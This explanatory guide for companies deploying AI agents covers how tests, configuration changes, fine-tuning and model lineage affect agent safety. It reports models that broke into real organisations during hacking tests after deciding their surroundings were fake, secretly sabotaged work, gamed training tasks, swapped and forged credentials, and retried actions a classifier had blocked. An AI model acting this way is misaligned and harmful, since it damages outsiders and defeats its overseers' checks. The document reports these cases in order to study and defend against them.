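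Newer models vary widely in how often they write that they might be in a test. In the AI-company job, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 12 of its 20 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in five, while models from other companies did so in two at most. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in seven of the 12 runs where it mentioned a test and four of the eight where it did not, which is too small a difference to show any effect. When Järviniemi and colleagues reconstructed the attack on the open-source maintainer, they left GPT-6 Astra out of the results because it recognised the simulation too often. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, may be no easier to test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI found more signs that this model knew it was being evaluated.

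These figures count only what models write down, and Anthropic acknowledges that a model's written reasoning does not always include everything that affects its behaviour. That reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

If a model suspects it is being tested, the result can be misleading in either direction. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models generally held back from attacking when they suspected a test of their alignment, which makes a model look safer than it is. A model that believes its surroundings are fake may instead conclude that it can't hurt anyone, and so behave worse than it would in a real job.

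Models can also wrongly conclude that their environment is simulated. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, which many human programmers also keep. AISI therefore advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that the environment is simulated. That seems right, since a model that excuses harm in this way may do the same in a real deployment.

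### Anthropic's four incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations. The company found a fourth in August. The four cases involved seven runs and four models in total.

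All four cases arose in exercises by the same outside firm, Irregular. In each exercise, the model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompt did not specify which systems were off limits.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site most Python software comes from. Fifteen real systems installed it in less than an hour. The model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing such a package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then wrongly concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

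Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the seven runs. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company, so the model attacked the real company and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real. Anthropic suspects that stopping was partly luck, because the model continued the attack in most re-runs from points in the same transcript. In the fourth case, from January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abort its task.

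Anthropic's pre-release audits had not shown behaviour this severe, though the company had seen milder versions. In a simulated business, for instance, Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices after earlier describing the practice as unethical. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits.

Running more ordinary tests would probably not have helped much. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six bad ones, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. The rate was low mostly because models seldom ended up in the wrong situation. Four of the six runs were repeats of a single exercise, so the failures were far from independent.

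The tests of Mythos 5 may have contained one faint warning. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, one with and one without some impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The version trained without them scored slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the drop was within the normal variation between runs. Anthropic released that version, which staff found much more usable. The company now considers dropping the tasks a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusual misconduct.

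### How often newer models do the same

After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations of them, in which another AI system plays the environment and tries to draw out bad behaviour. One recreates a hacking exercise that has no legitimate solution. Over 150 runs, Anthropic counted how often a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. In another set, the model is given ordinary software work that it can finish only by going beyond the limits of its sandbox.

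| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in software work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in both settings, though a severe-harm rate of about 30% is still high. The table also shows that a score in one setting reveals little about another. A buyer who saw only the software test would think Mythos 5.1 behaved almost perfectly.

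The AISI study also suggests that a failure rate depends on the test. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 tried to attack outsiders in no more than 1% of AISI's simulated runs, compared with a rate of about 30% for severe harm in Anthropic's exercise. The two studies counted somewhat different actions. AISI's challenges also gave the model a permitted target, while Anthropic's exercise gave it an impossible task and a simulator that encouraged it to misbehave. Both figures are correct for their own tests, but neither is a general failure rate for the model.

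Anthropic advises caution about the absolute rates. Nobody knows how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits. In every run that ended in severe harm, the model had correctly written that something about the situation was fake. Some of the simulated people's messages, which an AI had written, may have given this away. If so, the newer models would behave better in a real job than their results suggest. But Mythos 5 acted on the same belief while using the real internet, so a buyer cannot dismiss the results.

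### What testing has caught

Testing is still useful. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Deployers need agents to stay within authorised tasks, so these tests probably spared OpenAI's customers some incidents.

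Checks during training catch problems too. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after noticing that the model had begun to game its training tasks. It was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer.

Testing works in these cases because a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. A few clear failures are enough to show that a model misbehaves, but even thousands of passes leave room for rare or unfamiliar failures. Buyers are also never offered the models that developers shelve, so every model on offer has passed its developer's tests, including the ones that later cause incidents. Mythos 5, for example, had passed Anthropic's tests.

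### Whether products would have done the same

The incidents at Anthropic and AISI happened in hacking tests with the models' cyber filters deliberately turned off, so it would be unfair to treat them as failures of the products that customers buy. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. The cyber filters in its general products would also have stopped the three main incidents, because they flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in each, and a single flag is enough to end a session.

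This is a good objection, and it means that the incidents cannot be used to estimate how often the shop's refund agent will fail. But it applies to some customers more than others. Selected partners use Mythos 5 without cyber filters, according to Anthropic's account of its new security measures. Cyber filters also look for hacking, so there is no reason to expect them to stop a mistaken refund or a false statement to a customer. The PocketOS agent was a commercial product doing a routine job when it deleted the company's data.

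The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code, a broader safeguard, gave less consistent results. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the internal model's run looked too much like a normal exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow. After a block, Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action, which the classifier usually blocked too.

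The filters' protection therefore depends on the particular combination of model and filter. A buyer who relies on it needs to know that the same filter will run with the same settings when the agent is in use.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) goes beyond listing test scores and argues step by step that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. It claims, among other things, that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that known misconduct does little expected harm, and that severe hidden misconduct across many situations is very unlikely. It also lists weaknesses in its argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

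Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk was low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

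Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR has since obtained much wider access for the four hacking incidents, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interviews with staff who are allowed to share confidential information.

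A buyer would normally have far less information than METR did. METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic applies only to models with limited capabilities, so it weakens each time a vendor releases a more capable model.

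## How the system changes after it was vetted

The system a buyer vetted changes even if the buyer never switches to a more capable model. The vendor can release new weights under the same product name, a host can compress the model to save money, and the buyer's own staff can connect another tool. Most of these changes are routine maintenance, and many improve the agent. But a test result applies only to the configuration that was tested, and the product name usually stays the same when the configuration changes.

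What a deployer hears about a change depends on its contracts and products. The usual position is roughly this:

| What can change | Who can change it | Does the deployer hear about it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model behind a general name | Model developer | Often, but not for every update |
| The host's copy of the model | Cloud host or reseller | Sometimes, in a changelog |
| System prompt | Developer, product vendor, deployer | Rarely, for the parts that others write |
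| Harness | Product vendor or deployer | Release notes list updates, but not unknown bugs |
| Reasoning budget | Vendor sets the default, deployer can often override it | Sometimes, in a notice |
| Weights, through fine-tuning | Deployer or product vendor | Only if the vendor discloses its own tuning |
| Tools and third-party skills | Deployer adds them, suppliers update them | Of the addition, often not of the update |
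| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can edit the source | Rarely |
| Memory | The agent, and anyone whose text it reads | Rarely |
| Permissions | Deployer, and the owner of the receiving system | Of its own changes, if staff record them |

### The model behind the name

Vendors often sell a model under two kinds of name. An alias such as "gpt-4o" points to whichever version the vendor currently chooses, while a dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" is supposed to stay with one version. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

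Ristea and Mavroudis also checked whether dated names are stable. Between March and May 2026 they collected 11,600 replies from each of six OpenAI model names, using one account, one prompt and fixed settings. Each reply carried a fingerprint, a code that identifies OpenAI's server configuration, according to its documentation. Each of the four dated names returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints, and no fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of a model's replies.

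A customer cannot use the code to confirm that today's system is the one they tested last month. But a change in the code does not prove that the models behaved differently. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers, and moving to other hardware might change it without changing the weights. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and omits it from its newer interface.

*AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, notes that vendors announce when they retire a model but may not announce updates. In its example, a travel assistant has for months recommended non-stop flights first, as instructed, but after an update it occasionally ignores the instruction. No error appears, so the company finds out weeks later from its satisfaction scores.

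A host that runs someone else's model can also change it. Quantisation, which stores the weights with less numerical precision, cuts memory use and often speeds the model up, but slightly alters its outputs. Some sellers may not supply the named model at all. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers that offer cheap access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers do not sell. Of 24 endpoints (addresses at which a seller offers a model), 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The resellers' versions of models sometimes scored lower for harmfulness than the official ones and sometimes nearly twice as high. These figures come from three resellers chosen partly for their popularity,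 so they are weak evidence about large cloud hosts.

### The prompt, the harness and the reasoning budget

In spring 2026 Anthropic made Claude Code noticeably worse without changing the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model reasons before answering, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long that the screen seemed frozen. A notice in the product explained the change, but users disliked the results and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.
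- On 26 March it shipped an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug made the harness clear it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working with little record of why it had taken its earlier steps. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

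Customers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected. The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's staff, and the company took over a week to find the cause. These faults affected quality rather than authorisation, but an agent that loses its record of why it took one step can also lose its reason for avoiding another.

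Sometimes one person can change a prompt. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on X with system prompts altered by rogue employees or bad updates.

### OpenAI's harness experiment

The strongest evidence that configuration matters comes from tests OpenAI ran after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's models had been attempting ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can build a working attack on a software flaw. They had light, generic system prompts and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's products. OpenAI then built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside the task while attempting ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, this tendency "can drop over 100x" under the production harness and system prompt. The report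 names the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another, and OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary.

The system prompt in Codex encourages the model to stay within bounds, and together with the harness it seems to prevent nearly all of this behaviour. That is good news for people who use OpenAI's own products, and it supports the objection that the summer's incidents make the risk from ordinary products look greater than it is.

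The same result should worry a company that buys access to the model and writes its own harness, because without OpenAI's harness and prompt the failure rate could be a hundred times higher. Even a Codex customer cannot assume that the lower rate will last after the next prompt update. OpenAI also changed the harness and the prompt together, so this comparison does not show how much protection either would give alone. The remaining risk cannot be worked out from the ratio alone, because it depends on the starting rate. A hundredfold drop from 50% leaves 50 failures in every 10,000 runs, while the same drop from 1% leaves one.

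The reasoning budget also made a difference. During the original tests, agents had used a shared software store as an improvised message board, where they swapped credentials and methods. OpenAI found that an agent's chance of joining in could rise with task difficulty and the amount of reasoning it did. The 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products allow. A deployer who raises reasoning effort to get better answers may therefore also change how often the agent strays from its task, and should test for that.

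Other harness changes have much smaller effects. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three harnesses, giving 60,112 scored answers. Averaged across models, two harnesses lowered the safety score by 0.8 percentage points. The third, which splits a question into parts and combines the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

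Much of that drop came from the way the test worked. The third harness removed the multiple-choice options from the parts it sent out, and Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions could move a score by about 5 to 20 points. The averages also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, the third harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

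Gringras measured written answers, whereas OpenAI measured actions by agents with tools, and its production prompt was written to restrain those agents, so it is not surprising that one effect was much larger than the other. A deployer can't tell in advance which kind of change it is making, so it has to test its own combination of model and harness.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, often to teach it a company's style or trade. This changes the model's weights, so the result is a new model, even if the product keeps its name and the vendor still cites the original system card.

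*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports an experiment close to the shop's situation. Researchers trained small open models on 5,000 real booking-support messages. The average rate of strong refusals on a standard set of harmful requests then fell from 42.6% to single digits. The damage was worst when the training messages still contained personal data.

Ordinary quality checks can miss a loss of safety after fine-tuning. In *SafeTune* (2026), a small Llama model fine-tuned on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors scored nearly as well on medical questions as the original (50.6% against 52.5%), but its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Adjusting the weights afterwards raised the refusal rate to 72.0%. In another run, however, the same adjustment at full strength cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%. Repairs like this therefore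 need as much testing as the fine-tuning itself.

Training on agent tasks can have similar effects. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that models trained on harmless tasks, including closed commercial models, became better at those tasks but also more likely to complete harmful ones. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on made-up examples of tool use and tested it in a simulated job where it could leak information. It leaked information in 4.6% of runs before training and about 24% after. Filtering the harmful actions out of the training examples made no meaningful difference, and even examples written to be harmless from the start raised the rate to 15.5%. The researchers expect the problem to appear only in specific settings. If so, a general test could easily miss it.

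Fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models broke safety rules less often, and the overall difference could easily be due to chance. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found that the same model often improved on some safety tests and got worse on others. The original model's safety results are therefore a poor guide to the fine-tuned model's safety.

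### Tools, documents, memory and permissions

Suppose the shop adds a tool that changes delivery addresses. The model, prompt and refund limit stay the same, but the agent can now both redirect a parcel and refund it. Nobody vetted that combination, because the tool was added after the vetting.

Agents can load third-party skills, which are packages of instructions and code for a particular job. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) cites an audit of one marketplace, OpenClaw, in which 12% of the skills were malicious. A harmless skill can also change when its supplier updates it, so a check at installation covers only the version installed.

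Documents and memory change even more easily. If the agent looks up the returns policy on the shop's website, whoever edits that page also changes what the agent will refund. If it saves notes between sessions, one customer's false claim that "the manager allows refunds to other cards" could influence how it handles later tickets. An ordinary release process would not detect these changes because they don't alter the software.

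Permissions can be wider than staff realise, as PocketOS's token was, or widen later by accident. OpenAI's report warns that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks, and that "it is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once." It recommends having AI agents continually attack a company's own systems to check that the protections still hold.

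### Detecting a changed model from its answers

A customer who suspects an unannounced change can compare the model's answers with earlier ones, or with answers from a copy known to be genuine. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version classified nearly all the numbers as not prime, but half were prime, so its accuracy was close to chance. It had also stopped writing out its steps, although the prompt asked for them, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same period.

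Fixed questions reveal changes only in the skills they test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole answers instead. Let k(a, b) be the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt contain the same token, which is a word or part of one. If x and x′ are answers from a genuine copy, and y and y′ are answers from the endpoint, the difference between the two sources is

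D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E means the average over many pairs. If both sources run the same model in the same way, answers match across the sources as often as within them, and D is close to zero. To see whether D is larger than chance would produce, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates it.

The test used about ten answers to each of 25 prompts and had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a model that Gao and colleagues had quantised or watermarked. They then tested 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than $1 each, and found that the answers from 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released. A mistake in the sampling settings could have the same effect, so this did not prove that any host had cheated. The test was much weaker at detecting one of the mildest forms of compression.

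A host that wants to hide a substitution can make it hard to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its quantised copy, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The equality test failed to detect the substitution when only 20% of the answers came from the quantised copy. Asking the model its name did not help, since a system prompt can supply a false one. A host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

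The newest methods look for a few odd answers within a batch. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. For an answer of many tokens, the score is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where sₜ is how unlikely the model rates token t, Hₜ is the average it would expect at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. Honest hosts use different settings, which tend to shift the scores of the whole batch, so the method first adjusts for a common shift. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold set from genuine copies under many legitimate settings.

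The method for detecting model substitution had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints that served the advertised model. When a cheaper model wrote 10% of the answers, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting it with 200 requests in 13 of 16 cases. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. It never detected that substitution at 10% and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. The method also needs the advertised model's weights, so it can't be used on Claude, GPT or other closed models.

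For a closed model, the customer can only compare the endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. Chauvin and colleagues do this with prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that only one of them appears. The tester finds such prompts by sending many very short inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer.

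Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. But the method found usable prompts for only 78% of the endpoints in a larger survey, and it can fail where a host hides the model's reasoning. It also cannot show whether a change matters, because trivial and dangerous updates can produce the same test result.

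Secure hardware could provide stronger evidence of which model is running. The host runs the model in a protected part of the processor, which signs a statement of what it loaded. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced throughput by under 3% on a busy server, but by 15% when the server handled one request at a time. Deployers can use this method only if the host offers it, and a signature on the weights would not cover a harness, tools or documents that the deployer keeps elsewhere.

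### Testing for a change in conduct

The shop cares more about whether the agent now does things it shouldn't than about whether the weights changed. It can check the agent's behaviour with a regression suite, a fixed set of tests that it repeats after each change. It runs the old and new configurations on the same realistic tickets, with a dummy payment tool, and counts how many runs of each contain an unapproved tool call.

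Red Hat's open-source tool AgentTrust shows how to choose some of the test cases. It generates requests that an agent should handle, requests that it should refuse, and near misses. For a weather agent that reports only current conditions, a question about last winter's snowfall is a near miss. AgentTrust checks the tool calls as well as the reply, since an agent can refuse a request after calling a tool it should not have used. So far it tests only single exchanges, and the AI model that scores the replies may miss the same problems that the agent misses.

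Suppose the old configuration makes unapproved calls in 2 of 1,000 runs and the new one in 12 of 1,000. If the update made no difference, the best estimate of the shared rate is 14 in 2,000, or 0.007. The standard error, a measure of how much two samples would differ by chance, is

√(0.007 × 0.993 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0037

The observed difference is 0.012 − 0.002 = 0.010, so z = 0.010 / 0.0037 ≈ 2.7. By this formula, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. An exact calculation, which is safer with so few bad runs, gives slightly more than 1%. The shop should hold the update back and read the 12 runs.

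Smaller changes need much larger samples. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the number of runs needed for each configuration is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates.

| Rise in unapproved calls per 1,000 runs | Runs needed for each configuration |
|---|---|
| From 2 to 12 | About 1,100 |
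| From 2 to 6 | About 3,900 |
| From 2 to 4 | About 11,700 |
| From 2 to 3 | About 39,000 |

If each run costs 10p, checking for a doubling costs about £2,300. The tickets must vary for the runs to count as independent. A shop that tests every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year. Some failures are serious enough to delay the update without a statistical test, such as the new configuration deleting a database even once.

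When a vendor changes the model and the deployer rewrites its prompt in the same week, either change could cause a worse result. *AI Assurance* therefore recommends testing the two changes separately before testing them together.

### Pinning, notice and fresh vetting

Pinning means requesting one dated version of a model and fixing the versions of the harness, tools and skills. It takes little effort and prevents unexpected changes when the vendor points a model alias to a different version. It does not control what happens on the vendor's servers behind the dated name, and it stops working when the vendor retires that version. The deployer may then have to adapt to a year of changes at once, by the vendor's deadline.

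Pinning can also preserve old faults. A customer who pinned Claude Code to a version from early April 2026 would have kept the reasoning bug after Anthropic corrected it on 10 April. A deployer that stays with Mythos 5 does not get the better behaviour of Mythos 5.1. For ordinary software the danger is more direct, because attackers study published flaws and look for companies that have not installed the fix.

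Security fixes therefore need a faster route than other updates. The shop could install a fix immediately, require staff approval for every refund while the regression suite runs, and restore the £100 limit once the results are in. Approving every refund would be tedious for a day or two, but the shop would not have to leave the system unpatched or give an untested version full permissions.

Advance notice lets a deployer test a change before its customers encounter it, and contracts can require such notice. Vendors have some reason to withhold details, since a precise description of a new filter would help people get past it. Notice also covers only what the vendor knows, so Anthropic could announce the lower reasoning effort but not a bug it had not found.

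Repeating the full vetting after every edit would bring maintenance to a halt. A deployer can instead decide in advance which events require which checks:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, new host or fine-tuning | Safety tests and the whole regression suite |
| Change to the system prompt, harness or reasoning budget | The regression suite |
| New tool or skill, or a wider credential | A review of what the agent can now do in combination, then tests using the new access |
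| Unexplained shift in the model's answers or tool calls | The regression suite, and an inquiry to the vendor |
| An unauthorised action | Tests that recreate the situation |
| Three months without a known change | The regression suite, in case someone made an unannounced one |

Even the lighter checks take time. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and removes lines one at a time to see what each does. For changes that might make the model less capable, it has added waiting periods and gradual releases. A small company can't match that, but it can run a few hundred tickets through its system overnight and examine any that end in an unexpected payment.

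Documents and memory change too often for the shop to vet its agent again each time someone edits the returns policy or a customer sends a message. For those changes, it has to rely on enforced permissions, such as the £100 limit, and on keeping a copy of the text the agent read.

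## Lineage: which model this is and what it was made from

Pinning a version or retesting after a change works only if the deployer knows exactly which model it is running, and even a dated version name does not guarantee that. A lineage record is meant to identify the model by documenting its origins, changes and deployments. An investigator can use this record to trace the shop's refund agent back to its base model and training data. A developer who finds a fault in a base model can also use it to find the agents that run on copies of that model.

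Most documentation does not let a company trace an incident to the exact model version involved and what it was made from. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls model cards and similar documents snapshots because they describe a model at one release. It gives the example of a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which fine-tuned version was answering customers that day, which data went into it and who approved it. In many companies these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and emails. A lineage record connects them with identifiers that software can follow.

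### The base model Cursor did not mention

In March 2026 Cursor, whose coding agent PocketOS was using, launched its own model, Composer 2. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

According to VentureBeat, a developer called Fynn found out within hours by inspecting the traffic between Cursor's software and its servers, which contained the model's internal name, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The "rl" stands for reinforcement learning. Cursor confirmed the connection the same day, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said that Cursor had licensed access through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, although VentureBeat noted that Cursor may not at first have met the licence's attribution terms.

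Customers learned this by luck, because Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection on its previous model and soon blocked it on Composer 2 as well. A customer with a rule against Chinese models could have broken that rule for months without knowing.

### From base model to endpoint

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a much fuller lineage. Cursor compared several base models on its own tests and chose Kimi K2.5. It trained the model further, mostly on code, and then used reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions in the same harness that customers use. It also added layers that make the model faster, and first trained them on a checkpoint from the middle of the earlier training, so even a single product's lineage can branch.

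Accounts differ on how much Kimi contributed to the finished model. VentureBeat reports that a quarter of the total computing came from the base, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports a quarter of the pretraining. The next version, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists its additional training data as undisclosed, so a buyer knows the base model but not everything Cursor added.

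Merging combines the weights of two or more models, so the result has several parents. Distillation trains a new model on another model's outputs, so the new model may pick up the other's behaviour without containing any of its weights. A host may then quantise the finished model and serve the compressed copy from an endpoint. A complete record lists the parent models, data and method at each step, and ends with the endpoint that the agent calls.

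### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash identifies a file by its exact contents. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code, and the smallest change to the file produces an unrelated code. For example, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code.

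A developer can use hashes to let buyers check a model's weights:

1. The developer calculates a hash for each weight file and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with a private key, which it keeps secret.
3. The buyer downloads the weights and checks the signature with the developer's public key.
4. The buyer recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest. A mismatch means that a file is damaged or that someone has changed it.
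5. The buyer's software repeats the comparison each time it loads the model, and stores the result with the date.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in shows why names alone are not enough to identify software. One agent got an internal software store to save the agent's own content under the name of a trusted test image. Any computer that requested the image by name could have received the substitute, though OpenAI found no evidence that one did. A computer that checked for the expected hash could have rejected the substitute.

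The same report describes agents that obtained a signing key for the store and used it to forge administrator credentials, which the store accepted. A valid signature proves only that someone used the key, so a developer has to protect its keys and be able to cancel a stolen one.

Hashes also can't show that two models are related. Quantising a model, or just saving it in another file format, produces a completely different hash. Whoever makes the new copy has to record the hash of the old one, or the connection is lost.

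### Component lists

Software companies already publish machine-readable lists of the components in their products, so that customers can check whether a product contains a flawed component. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI models too. SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for AI and for datasets, with fields for a model's type, training and limitations, and a "trainedOn" relationship that links a model to a dataset. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models, to which a vendor can attach a model card, and a "pedigree" field that lists a component's ancestors.

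Neither format checks that the entries are true. Cursor could have published a valid list that left out Kimi K2.5. If it had signed the list, customers would at least have had proof of who made the false statement.

Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording the base model's exact version, where the company got it and any licence restrictions. For fine-tuning, they link each training run to a dataset version and to the approval for using that data. They also give version numbers to prompts, tool definitions and safety policies. The record for the shop's refund agent might look like this, depending on whether the shop runs an open model or rents a closed one:

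| Field | Open model on the shop's own server | Closed model from a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | refund-agent, live since 3 November | refund-agent, live since 3 November |
| Model | support-7b, version 4, 8-bit copy | The vendor's dated model name |
| Hash of the weights | 7d1e…c40a, checked at each start | Unknown |
| Parent | support-7b, version 4, full precision: b853…19fe | Not disclosed |
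| Base model | The developer's signed release: 20c6…e7d2 | Not disclosed |
| Fine-tuning data | Ticket set 12, personal data removed: e91b…530c | Not disclosed |
| Prompt and harness | Prompt 31, harness 2.8, with a hash for each | Prompt 31, harness 2.8, with a hash for each |
| Tools and limits | Orders (read only); refunds up to £100 | Orders (read only); refunds up to £100 |
| Approved by | Head of support, 2 November | Head of support, 2 November |

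### Models the buyer cannot hash

Most buyers are in the position shown in the right-hand column. The vendor keeps the weights on its own servers or a cloud host's, and the customer receives only text and tool calls.

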